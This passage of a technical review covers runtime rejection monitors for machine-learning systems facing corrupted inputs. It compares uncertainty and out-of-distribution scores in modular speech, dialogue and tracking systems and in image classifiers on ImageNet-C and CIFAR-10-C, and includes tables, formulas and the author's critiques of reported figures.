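- **Dialogue.** ConvLab-2 handles tasks such as booking a hotel. One module interprets the user's sentence, one keeps a record of the conversation, one decides on a reply and one puts it into words. The measure is the share of dialogues in which the system completes its task.
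- **Speech recognition.** In systems built with the SpeechBrain toolkit, an encoder turns sound into lists of numbers and a decoder turns those into text. The measure is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. A transcript can contain any number of inserted words, so the rate can exceed 1.

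The speech system came in four versions. Two transcribe English audiobooks and use the same type of encoder, but English-RNN has a recurrent network as its decoder, while English-Transformer has a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other two transcribe Italian. Italian-RNN has the same design as English-RNN, and Italian-Wav2Vec2 uses an encoder first trained on unlabelled speech.

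Wang and colleagues used 15 corruptions, five for each medium, at three severity levels each. For images, they took Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, reduced contrast and pixelation from ImageNet-C. For text, they wrote digits as words, deleted letters, replaced letters, swapped letters or inserted common misspellings. For audio, they added reverberation, distortion or background noise, or changed the speed or the pitch. The levels of a corruption can differ in kind as well as strength. For example, level 1 of the speed corruption slows a recording to 0.8 times its normal speed, while levels 2 and 3 play it at 1.5 and 2 times.

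The two OOD scores were Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, both computed from the second-to-last layer of a module. For uncertainty, Wang and colleagues ran each module ten times with Monte Carlo dropout, switching off 10% of the units, and measured how far the outputs differed. They did this in two ways. Leaving aside a weighting factor, the formulas come down to:

run-to-run disagreement = average of dist(p(i), p(j)) over all pairs of runs

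disagreement with the normal output = (1/T) Σ dist(p(i), p(0))

Here p(i) is the output of run i, p(0) is the output with dropout off, and T is 10. The distance measure depends on the type of output. For boxes it reflects how much they overlap, and for sentences it reflects how many word sequences they share.

### How much harm the corruptions did

The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' results for clean inputs and for severity level 3. For tracking and dialogue, it shows the version that did best on clean inputs.

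| System | Measure | Clean | Least harmful corruption, level 3 | Most harmful corruption, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Error (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.068 (pixelation) | 0.170 (contrast) |
| Tracking | MOTA (higher is better) | 0.765 | 0.624 (pixelation) | 0.283 (contrast) |
| Dialogue | Success rate | 70.5% | 55.6% (digits as words) | 3.2% (swapped letters) |
| English-RNN | Word error rate | 0.212 | 0.243 | 1.159 (speed) |
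| English-Transformer | Word error rate | 0.035 | 0.174 (pitch) | 0.981 (speed) |

The dialogue system was fragile even under mild corruption. Its success rate fell from 70.5% to 47.5% when letters were swapped in about 15% of words, to 20.6% at 45% of words, and to 3.2% at 75%. Writing numbers as words throughout ("two" for "2") lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, even though it doesn't change the meaning of the request.

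Some of the damage at level 3 may be unavoidable. Wang and colleagues listened to recordings at level 1 and judged that people could still understand them, but they don't describe checking the higher levels. Level 3 of the contrast corruption uses a factor of 0.05, which may leave little visible.

Good results on clean inputs did not predict good results on corrupted ones. English-Transformer had a much lower word error rate than English-RNN on clean speech (0.035 versus 0.212), but a much higher one under the heaviest background noise (0.896 versus 0.243).

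Several of the published percentages should be read with care. Wang and colleagues report that level 3 corruption raised speech errors by 530% on average, but English-Transformer dominates that average because its error rate on clean speech was so low. For tracking, their text gives an average drop of 59.5% at level 3, but the table shows that figure for one tracker under one corruption, and all the table's level 3 entries average about 41%. The clean error rates of the two Italian systems also seem to be swapped. The table lists 0.249 for Italian-RNN and 0.299 for Italian-Wav2Vec2, but the percentage increases beside them are correct only if the two rates are exchanged.

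The steering results suggest that a monitor could reject individual networks instead of whole images. Under the heaviest motion blur, the three networks had errors of 0.104, 0.233 and 0.183, and their averaged output had an error of 0.143. If a monitor had discarded the two worse networks, the error would have fallen by 27% and the system would still have accepted every image. The network that did best under blur was the worst of the three on clean images, so no fixed choice of network would be best for both. Wang and colleagues suggested rejecting individual modules in this way but did not test it.

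### Noticing a corruption and predicting an error

Wang and colleagues tested whether a score responds to corruption by estimating the probability that a corrupted input scores higher than its clean original. This probability is about 0.5 if corruption doesn't affect the score and 1 if corruption always raises it. They also compared each severity level with the one below it. Their published score tables cover tracking, dialogue and speech, but not steering.

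Corruption was usually easiest to detect in the module that receives the raw input. In English-Transformer, Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 in the encoder for all five corruptions at level 1, but between 0.46 and 0.51 in the decoder, no better than chance. Kernel density showed the same pattern in the tracking system, scoring 1.00 in the detector for every corruption at level 1 and at most 0.49 in the only tracker that is a neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the first module takes in the corrupted data directly.

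Kernel density in the speech systems is a large exception. In the decoder, it gave 1.00 for every corruption at level 1 in all four systems, and in English-RNN it detected corruption better in the decoder than in the encoder. Whether the first module is best for detecting corruption therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

The encoder and decoder also differed in which recordings they ranked as most unfamiliar. When Wang and colleagues listed the most unfamiliar 1% of the English test set (26 recordings) according to each module, the two lists never had more than three recordings in common. Lists of the top 10% usually shared less than 15% of their entries, and two unrelated lists would share 10% by chance.

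A score that detects corruption is of little use for rejection unless it also shows which outputs are wrong. For the speech systems, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely a rise in a module's score went with a rise in word error rate. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of recordings that come in the same order on both quantities minus the share that come in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated quantities. The table gives their results for background noise at level 3, with disagreement from the normal output as the uncertainty score and kernel density as the OOD score.

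| System | Encoder uncertainty | Decoder uncertainty | Encoder OOD score | Decoder OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-RNN | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| English-Transformer | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Italian-RNN | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Italian-Wav2Vec2 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Decoder uncertainty tracked the errors better than encoder uncertainty for every corruption and level in all four systems. The decoder's OOD score usually did better than the encoder's too, but in English-RNN neither score was meaningfully related to the errors. Kernel density in that system's decoder still separated clean from mildly corrupted speech almost perfectly, so a score can detect noisy recordings without helping to choose which transcripts to reject.

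The way Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty may explain part of the decoder's advantage. They compared the encoder's ten outputs as lists of numbers and the decoder's as sentences, and the word error rate also compares sentences. An encoder can also represent a sound in an unusual way that the decoder still turns into the right words. The result is limited because the correlations concern changes from the clean version of a recording, which a deployed system never has.

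The result agrees with the best rule for covariate shift, which has no term for unfamiliarity. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, their work on detecting runways during landing. They separate OOD monitors from out-of-model-scope monitors, which are meant to detect inputs on which a particular model will fail, whether or not those inputs look familiar.

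Uncertainty also sometimes failed to rise when performance dropped. Under heavy noise, the neural tracker often found nothing to track. All ten dropout runs then returned the same empty result, so disagreement between runs fell as the system failed. When noise rose from level 2 to level 3, the chance that this disagreement rose was only 0.02, compared with 0.63 for disagreement with the normal output. In the dialogue system, writing digits as words lowered the success rate, but for one of the two networks tested as the sentence-interpreting module, the chance that uncertainty rose at level 1 was only 0.06 or 0.07.

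In a later study of driving, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) also found that measurements near the output predict errors well. They tested whether a monitor needs a model's hidden-layer values by training small networks to predict bad frames for LaneSegNet, which draws lane maps from camera images, and for VAD, which plans a car's path. For LaneSegNet, a monitor that used hidden values ranked a random bad frame above a random good one 78.0% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a monitor that used only the finished lane map. For VAD, the figures were 86.8% with hidden values and 92.4% with the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. Adding hidden values to these outside measurements brought no clear improvement. Scores that measured only how unusual LaneSegNet's hidden values were did worse, reaching 72.9% at best.

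Rejecting frames reduced the average error modestly. The monitor that used the finished lane map flagged 33% of frames, and the rest had an average error of 0.43 metres, compared with 0.50 metres for all frames. Advani and colleagues used ordinary driving data without added corruptions, so their result supports the general pattern but does not show that it holds in fog or with a dirty lens.

### Five ways to reject 1% of recordings

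Wang and colleagues report gains from rejection only for the speech system. They also corrupted images and text and scored modules that process them, but they report no gain from rejection for steering, tracking or dialogue. Their headline improvement of up to 38% is therefore not evidence that rejection helps with corrupted images or text.

For the rejection test they used two scores from the decoder, namely its disagreement with the normal output and its kernel density. They ranked all recordings with the same corruption and severity, rejected the worst n and recalculated the word error rate for the rest. The full results are for n equal to 1% of the recordings, which is 99% coverage. The five strategies were:

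1. Uncertainty only: reject the n most uncertain recordings.
2. OOD only: reject the n most unfamiliar recordings.
3. Uncertainty, then OOD: reject the n/2 most uncertain recordings, then the n/2 most unfamiliar.
4. OOD, then uncertainty: the same in the opposite order.
5. Both at once: rank the recordings by each score separately, then reject the top n that are common to both lists.

The paper is ambiguous about strategy 5. The strategy's name refers to rejecting "either" uncertain or unfamiliar recordings, which suggests that ranking near the top of one list is enough, but its description requires ranking near the top of both. Suppose the system must reject 26 recordings. One recording ranks first for uncertainty and 900th for unfamiliarity, and another ranks 40th on both lists. The system would reject the first recording if one high ranking is enough, but might well reject the second if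 both rankings must be high.

The results fit the "common" reading better. For English-RNN with pitch shift at level 2, uncertainty alone reduced the error rate by 7.1% and the OOD score alone increased it by 0.1%, but strategy 5 reduced it by 27.6%. If strategy 5 had rejected only recordings from the top 26 of either list, the reduction could not have been much larger than the sum of the two separate effects. It must have rejected some very bad transcripts that were in neither top 26, which would happen if the lists were extended until they had 26 recordings in common.

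The results for strategies 3 and 4 probably came from a different procedure than the one described in the text. If each strategy gave half the budget to each score, the two would reject nearly the same recordings and have nearly the same effect. For English-RNN with mild reverberation, however, strategy 3 increased the error rate by 0.6% and strategy 4 reduced it by 27.6%, exactly the same as using the OOD score alone and uncertainty alone, respectively. In 12 of the 15 tests on that system, strategy 3 matches the OOD-only result to the last digit. Only strategy 5 is therefore useful evidence about combining the scores.

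The table shows selected relative reductions in word error rate from rejecting 1% of recordings. The last column is the original rate lowered by the combined reduction.

| System and corruption | Word error rate before | Uncertainty only | OOD only | Combined (strategy 5) | Word error rate after (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-RNN, speed, level 1 | 0.214 | 36.0% | 1.5% | 37.9% | 0.133 |
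| English-RNN, pitch, level 2 | 0.170 | 7.1% | −0.1% | 27.6% | 0.123 |
| English-RNN, background noise, level 3 | 0.243 | 1.9% | −0.4% | 8.5% | 0.222 |
| English-Transformer, pitch, level 2 | 0.065 | 4.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 0.057 |
| English-Transformer, reverberation, level 3 | 0.852 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.851 |
| Italian-RNN, pitch, level 1 | 0.336 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 0.324 |
| Italian-Wav2Vec2, pitch, level 2 | 0.291 | 3.9% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 0.275 |

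The headline figure comes from the 37.9% in the top row, and uncertainty alone provided 36.0% of it. Gains above 10% are common only in English-RNN. In the other three systems, 44 of the 45 combined gains are below 10%, and the largest are 12.3% for English-Transformer, 3.6% for Italian-RNN and 5.4% for Italian-Wav2Vec2.

The combination still beat both single scores in 57 of the 60 tests, tied in one and lost narrowly in two. Uncertainty was the better single score in most tests of English-RNN, while the OOD score was better in most tests of English-Transformer. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021), an earlier comparison of uncertainty scores, similarly found no score that was best for every dataset and threshold. A combination is therefore attractive when operators cannot know in advance which score will work best.

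Wang and colleagues ranked a complete batch of recordings and always rejected 1% of it, which is an important difference from a runtime monitor. A preset threshold would reject more recordings whenever corruption raised their scores, and the experiment does not show how many more. Wang and colleagues also did not report how much rejection helped on clean speech, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit is related to corruption. English-RNN had almost the same error rate on clean speech (0.212) as on slowed speech (0.214), and rejection might have helped just as much on the clean recordings.

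### Where the large and small gains come from

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the gains range from 38% to almost nothing. Let w be the word error rate before rejection, ρ the share of recordings rejected and x the average word error rate of the rejected recordings. If every recording has equal weight, then

rate after rejection = (w − ρx) / (1 − ρ)

relative improvement = ρ(x − w) / ((1 − ρ)w).

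The two calculations below are inferences from the published tables, and Wang and colleagues do not make them. The assumption of equal weight matters because a rate that pools all words gives long recordings more weight than short ones.

The largest gain was for English-RNN on slowed speech, where rejecting 1% of inputs reduced the word error rate from 0.214 to 0.133. The rejected transcripts therefore averaged about 8.2 errors per spoken word ((0.214 − 0.99 × 0.133) / 0.01). Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed one per spoken word, so at least seven of those eight errors must be inserted words. If no transcript had an error rate above 1, rejecting 1% could have lowered the overall rate by at most 3.7%.

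This points to a few runaway transcripts, in which the decoder keeps producing text long after the speech has ended. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) documented this fault in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances*, using a recogniser trained on the same English audiobooks. Its word error rate on clean audiobooks was only 4.7%, but 170 of 39,323 short recordings of British conversation produced at least 200 characters of text, and some five-second recordings produced more than 500. In one example, the part of the network that selects which sound to transcribe next kept returning to the same stretch of audio, and the output repeated "HU".

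Two other facts support the inference. SpeechBrain's *CRDNN with CTC/Attention and RNNLM trained on LibriSpeech*, the public description of what appears to be the English-RNN model, gives a word error rate of 3.09% on the audiobook test, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 21.2% on clean speech. A mild change of pitch also reduced this system's error rate from 21.2% to 11.4%. Changing the pitch should not make speech easier to transcribe, but it could easily stop a few recordings from triggering the fault. A mistake in how Wang and colleagues set up the model could also explain the high error rate on clean speech, and the tables alone don't show which explanation is right.

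If runaway transcripts are the cause, a much simpler check might give most of the headline gain. Keung and colleagues trained a small model to predict how long each transcript should be and cut off any text beyond 1.3 times that length. This left only 10 of the 170 overlong transcripts and did not change the error rate on audiobooks. Cutting a transcript short does not correct it, but it stops one recording from adding hundreds of errors. Newer designs also have this fault. *A Comprehensive Solution to Connect Speech Encoder and Large Language Model* (2024) describes recognisers built on language models that repeat a phrase up to the length limit when the audio differs from their training data, often where it contains only music or noise.

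One of the smallest gains came under the heaviest reverberation, where English-Transformer had an error rate of 0.852 and the combined strategy improved it by 0.17%. If a perfect detector had rejected 1% of the recordings, all with every word wrong (x = 1), the rate would have fallen to (0.852 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 0.8505. That is an improvement of about 0.18%, close to the reported figure. The gain could have been much larger only if the rejected transcripts had error rates above 1.

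Wang and colleagues take the weak results at high severity as a sign that the scores need improvement. That may be partly true, since the scores' correlations with error sometimes fell at level 3, but the 1% limit on rejections may restrict the gain as much as the detector does. When 85% of words are wrong, even rejecting 5% of recordings, each with every word wrong, would lower the word error rate by only about 0.9%. The sensible response at that error rate is to refuse nearly everything, and a test that accepts 99% of inputs cannot show whether a monitor would do so.

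The same formula makes one of the medium-sized gains look better. English-Transformer had an error rate of only 6.5% on speech with a moderate pitch shift. The reported gains imply that the average error rate was about 33% for recordings rejected for uncertainty alone, about 52% for those rejected for unfamiliarity alone, and about 86% for those rejected by the combination. The combination found recordings that the system had transcribed very badly, which is better evidence for combining the two checks than the headline gain of 38%.

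### Later work on systems with several modules

No later study appears to have repeated this experiment on the same four systems or on newer ones. Researchers have continued to test combined scores. For example, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests them on brain recordings. Others have examined how errors and uncertainty pass from one module to the next.

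Wang and colleagues left open how to find the module responsible for a wrong output. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) offers a method for chains of two models that predict a number. The first model turns an input w into μ₁(w), and the second turns that into the prediction μ₂(μ₁(w)). The total error is |y − μ₂(μ₁(w))|, where y is the true value. The method splits this error into a part from each model, which could help an operator see which model needs attention. It then uses both parts to build a range that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. A transcript or a dialogue has no such single numerical error, so the method does not directly solve the problem for the speech system.

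Uncertainty can spread in more ways in systems built around large language models. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish how it spreads within a model, between the components of a system, and through the people and organisations that use the output. They warn that early errors can build up from one stage to the next in ways that are hard to detect. The paper contributes a classification and a list of five open research problems.

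Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, shows with a simulation why checking each module separately is not enough. A robot has to predict where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One module estimates its position and another its velocity, and each reports its own uncertainty correctly. The error in the predicted position is the position error plus three times the velocity error, so its variance is

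σ_p² + 9σ_v² + 6ρσ_pσ_v,

where σ_p and σ_v are the typical errors of the two modules and ρ is the correlation between them. Neither module's report contains ρ. A robot that assumes the errors are independent sets it to zero.

With a true correlation of 0.9, the robot's 95% range contained the obstacle's real position only 86.5% of the time. Collisions rose to 39.7 per 10,000 crossings, compared with 8.7 for a robot given the true correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, the range was much too wide, and the robot spent 10.9 time steps standing still instead of 6.7. Both modules passed their individual checks throughout.

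Baral's simulation does not include corrupted inputs, but a blurred camera image fed to both modules could plausibly make their errors correlated. Thresholds set on each module separately would then give the wrong error rate for the whole system. Baral recommends passing information about the correlation between modules, using a cautious bound when the correlation is unknown, or calibrating the final output directly. In the simulation, 250 joint samples brought the range within two percentage points of its 95% target in more than 92% of repeated trials. Operators would need to collect such samples under the conditions they expect and check them again when those conditions change.

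## Experiments on corrupted images

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of rejection only for speech, so the evidence about images comes from studies of single classifiers. Most of these studies use ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C, a smaller benchmark that applies the same kinds of corruption, at five severity levels, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Their results are not always easy to compare, because some fix the accuracy and report the remaining coverage, some fix the threshold and let both accuracy and coverage change, and some average over every possible coverage.

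### The coverage needed to regain clean accuracy

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) measured how many images a ResNet-50 would have to refuse, when corruptions such as noise or fog make it less accurate, to become as accurate as it was on clean images. The model classified 80.84% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the corruption types. The last column divides that accuracy by 80.84%, which gives the highest coverage (share of images accepted) at which the model could regain its clean accuracy if it refused only images it misclassified.

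| Severity | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage limit at 80.84% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 58.9% | 72.9% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 32.8% |

Real scores fall well short of these limits. At severity 2, the network could answer 52.3% of the photographs using the maximum softmax probability and 58.6% using the best score that Cattelan and Silva tried. Coverage was roughly 40% at severity 3 and 25% at severity 4, depending on the score.

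For 1,000 photographs at severity 2, the softmax score cuts wrong answers from 411 to about 100 but also withholds about 166 correct answers. The better score leaves about 112 wrong answers and withholds about 115 correct ones. The two systems are equally accurate on the photographs they answer, but the second gives about 50 more correct answers.

These figures assume that the right threshold is already known. The target is the network's accuracy on clean photographs when it rejects none, so a threshold set on clean photographs to meet that target would accept everything. To find the right threshold for severity 2, operators would need labelled photographs corrupted at that severity.

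The better score starts from the logits, the raw class numbers z(k) that the softmax function converts into shares. It subtracts their mean z̄ from each, divides by a measure of their overall size and takes the largest result:

confidence = (max over k of z(k) − z̄) / (Σ |z(j) − z̄|^p)^(1/p).

When the exponent p is large, the biggest logits dominate the sum and the hundreds of improbable classes hardly affect it. Cattelan and Silva chose p using 5,000 labelled photographs, all of them clean. Fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result.

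Cattelan and Silva developed the score because the softmax scores of some accurate networks are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the softmax score, an EfficientNet-V2-XL network never got its error on clean photographs below 5%, however many it refused. The new score brought the error down to 2% when the network answered 55.3% of them. Such networks tend to be underconfident, giving too much probability to classes that are almost certainly wrong. Cattelan and Silva suspect that training with softened labels is the cause but did not establish this.

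The correction noticeably improved 58 of the 84 ImageNet networks they tested. On VGG16, an older network, the new score was slightly worse than the softmax score, so they recommend comparing the two scores on labelled data and keeping the softmax score where it performs better.

### Rejecting errors from both kinds of shift

A deployed classifier may receive a clean image of a dog, a blurred image of a dog (covariate shift) and an image of a fox, a class it was not trained on (semantic shift). Its operators want to avoid wrong answers on all three. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) puts these cases into one framework, in which errors on all three count equally toward the selective risk.

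Even a perfect OOD detector would accept familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore evaluate each score with a single risk–coverage curve on a mixed test set, instead of testing error detection and OOD detection separately.

They also found a weakness in softmax scores. Multiplying all the logits by a constant never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher softmax share. An arbitrary feature of the network can therefore make a score look better or worse. Their remedy is the margin between the two largest logits:

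margin = z(1) − z(2), with the logits in descending order.

Doubling every logit doubles every margin and leaves the order of the margins unchanged. Liang and colleagues also propose a geometric version, which first divides each logit by the length of the weight vector that produces it. The margin then measures one class's lead in terms of distances inside the network.

A simulation with four overlapping clusters of points shows when this helps. At 80% coverage, the margin rejected points near the boundaries between classes, while the softmax scores rejected points near the centre of the diagram, where all four classes meet. Small random shifts mostly produced errors near the boundaries, so the margin did better. When the shifts were large enough to mix the clusters thoroughly, the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this case less important because nobody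 would deploy a classifier that performs so badly. But the ResNet-50 came close to it at severity 5, where it classified only 26.5% of photographs correctly, and such conditions can arise after a camera is deployed.

Their ImageNet test used EVA, a large classifier with 88.76% accuracy on clean photographs. It combined 50,000 clean photographs with 19 corrupted copies of each at severity 3 and 17,256 photographs of unknown classes. On clean photographs mixed with unknown classes, the selective risk for most scores rose almost to its level without rejection as coverage approached zero. Only the two margins and a nearest-neighbour score avoided this rise. A monitor using one of the other scores could have become less reliable as its operators made it stricter.

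### Scores that compare right and wrong answers

Existing OOD scores ask how close an image lies to the training data. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask instead whether it lies closer to images that the classifier got right or to images that it got wrong. Their starting point is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w(x) the density of those it labels wrongly. The best confidence score is then the likelihood ratio

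s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order works equally well.

This agrees with Chow's rule. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that its answer to x is correct:

P(correct | x) = a · p_c(x) / [a · p_c(x) + (1 − a) · p_w(x)].

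The probability rises whenever the ratio rises, so both rules reject the same inputs first. What Heng and Soh add is a way to estimate the order without trusting the softmax shares. They take labelled training images, separate those the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and build two selectors:

- Δ-MDS computes a Mahalanobis distance to each group, using its own class means and covariance matrix, and subtracts one from the other.
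- Δ-KNN finds the nearest neighbours of the new image in each group and compares the average logarithms of the distances. Between 25 and 50 neighbours worked well.

They also add either selector to the logit margin, with a weight that keeps one score from drowning out the other.

The lemma holds for any mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, provided that p_c and p_w describe that mixture. But the estimates come from training images, so the order may not stay right for heavy blur, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

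Heng and Soh tested EVA and a version of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They summarised each risk–coverage curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. The table gives Cattelan and Silva's normalised area, where 0 means perfect ranking and 1 means random rejection. Each shifted set also includes the clean ImageNet photographs.

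| Score | CLIP, clean | CLIP, ImageNet-C | CLIP, sketches | EVA, clean | EVA, ImageNet-C | EVA, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.542 | 0.328 | 0.524 | 0.256 | 0.215 | 0.319 |
| Energy | 0.901 | 1.590 | 0.975 | 0.590 | 0.474 | 0.641 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.680 | 0.322 | 0.236 | 0.271 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.643 | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.321 | 0.234 | 0.265 |
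| SIRC | 1.040 | 0.612 | 0.968 | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.350 |
| Logit margin | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.197 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.311 | 0.183 | 0.164 | 0.189 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.272 | 0.187 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Δ-MDS + margin | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.172 |
| Δ-KNN + margin | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.182 |

On ImageNet-C, the ordinary distance scores did worse than the softmax score for both models, while the versions that compare right with wrong answers did better. Distance from the training data was therefore useful once the score accounted for the classifier's mistakes. SIRC, the cautious combination of softmax and OOD scores, also did worse than the softmax score. Energy, which measures only how unfamiliar an input is, was worse than random rejection for CLIP.

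Most of the gain still comes from the margin, which needs no training images and takes one subtraction to compute. For EVA on ImageNet-C, average selective risk fell from 6.4% with the softmax score to 5.5% with the margin and 5.1% with the best combination, so the margin accounts for about 70% of the improvement. For CLIP, it accounts for about 65%.

Those averages include very low coverages that few operators would use. The published areas imply that EVA would get about 21% of the combined set wrong if it answered everything, and CLIP about 33%. Heng and Soh do not give the coverage at a fixed accuracy in their main results, so the improvement from 6.4% to 5.1% does not directly show how many fewer inputs a system would refuse. Because the test mixes clean and corrupted photographs, a score can also do well partly by refusing the corrupted ones.

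### Why rejection falls short of perfection

A better score removes only part of the distance from perfect rejection. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the monitor reached 84.4% accuracy at 90% coverage, while perfect rejection would have reached 88.9%. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference, here 4.5 percentage points, the selective-classification gap. They bound it by a sum of five terms:

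- Label noise: some images are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would often be wrong about them.
- Model limits: on the accepted images, the network is less likely to be right than the best possible classifier.
- Ranking error: the system accepts the wrong images. This term is the average probability of a correct answer on the best possible selection, minus the average on the images the system actually accepts.
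- Sampling noise: a test on n images gives an uncertain estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Leftover causes, chiefly imperfect training and distribution shift.

The list is useful for diagnosis because each cause has its own remedy. Cleaner labels don't improve the ranking, and a new score doesn't make a weak network stronger. But the terms are not shares of the gap. On the accepted images, label noise and model limits together equal the whole selective risk, which was 15.6% in the example, more than three times the gap. (This follows the verbal description of model limits. The printed formula can assign a large error to a perfect classifier.)

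Calibration adjusts the shares until a share of 0.9 means 90% accuracy. If this leaves the order unchanged, the system accepts the same images at any given coverage. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax step. With two classes, it can never change the order, because the share depends only on the difference between two logits. With more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three:

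| Logits | Largest share at T = 1 | Largest share at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The system would accept the first image before the second at T = 1, and the second before the first at T = 3. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two images tie only at isolated temperatures. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the shares more accurate for all three of their networks but left the gap almost unchanged. An ensemble of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging their outputs changes the order of the images.

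A large change in T can swap the order of many pairs of images, because two images that tie at a single temperature stay in the new order beyond it. This weakens the argument about isolated temperatures. Cattelan and Silva's results on ImageNet show the effect. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual temperature, fitted to make the shares accurate, lowered the normalised area from 0.44 to 0.35, while a temperature chosen to improve the ranking lowered it to 0.20. As T gets very small, the order approaches that of the logit margin. Temperature scaling therefore does little for rejection when it is fitted for calibration, but fitting it for ranking can help a network with many classes and a poor softmax score. It still cannot use any information beyond the logits.

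Rabanser and Papernot tested whether better ranking is possible by training a small second network to predict the first network's errors from its hidden-layer values. The ranking can improve if the second network predicts errors better than the first network's own confidence does. On CIFAR-10, the second network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it clearly outperformed the softmax score but had little advantage over the ensemble.

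On CIFAR-10-C, Rabanser and Papernot found that the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below its limit as corruption increased across three severities. The limit already accounts for the network's lower accuracy, so rejection had also become worse at separating errors from correct predictions. They conclude that rejection needs to be combined with shift detection or with training that makes the model more robust.

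### What higher severity costs in coverage

Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, put numbers on this. They trained a committee of sixteen networks on CIFAR-10. Eight learned from clean photographs, and eight specialists learned from photographs with weak adversarial changes. The committee averages its members' shares to reach an answer and refuses an image when the members disagree too much. The score is the Jensen–Shannon disagreement:

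J(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₁₀ p(a).

Here p_k contains the shares from member k, p̄ is their average and K is 16. The entropy H is 0 when one class has the whole share and 1 when all ten classes have equal shares. If half the members are certain of "dog" and the other half of "cat", J is 0.30, well above the threshold of about 0.10. If all sixteen give "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.45, J is 0 and the committee answers even though every member is unsure, because J measures only disagreement between members.

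Jung and Lau set the threshold on a mixture of clean and adversarially altered photographs, aiming for 95% accuracy on accepted images, and then kept it fixed. They used no CIFAR-10-C images to train the model or set the threshold. The first four columns below give their results, averaged over fifteen corruptions and five repetitions. The last two give approximate counts calculated from those averages.

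| Severity | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images | Coverage | Errors avoided per 1,000 | Correct answers withheld per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 64.9% | 86 | 265 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 57.4% | 112 | 314 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 97.7% | 50.1% | 146 | 353 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 96.5% | 42.1% | 196 | 383 |
| 5 | 69.7% | 93.6% | 32.1% | 283 | 397 |

At severity 5, accuracy rises from 69.7% on all images to 93.6% on those the committee accepts, but the committee rejects 68% of all images. It would have classified roughly 58% of the rejected images correctly. Perfect rejection could have reached the same accuracy while accepting 74% of the images.

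Part of the improvement at high severity comes from refusing more images, rather than from better choosing which ones to refuse. If the committee had kept its coverage at the severity 1 level of 64.9% by accepting a random selection of the images it had refused, its accuracy at severity 5 would have been about 76%. Ranking the extra images by disagreement would probably have given a higher accuracy, but still below 93.6%. Up to 18 points of the 24-point gain may therefore depend on the additional refusals.

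Rejection is least efficient when corruption is mild. At severity 1, the committee withholds about three correct answers for every error it avoids, compared with 1.4 at severity 5. Mild corruption also hardly changes the disagreement score. A corrupted image showed more disagreement than a clean one only 59% of the time at severity 1, compared with 80% at severity 5. Many of the refusals at severity 1 therefore probably result from a strict threshold, which would also reject many clean photographs.

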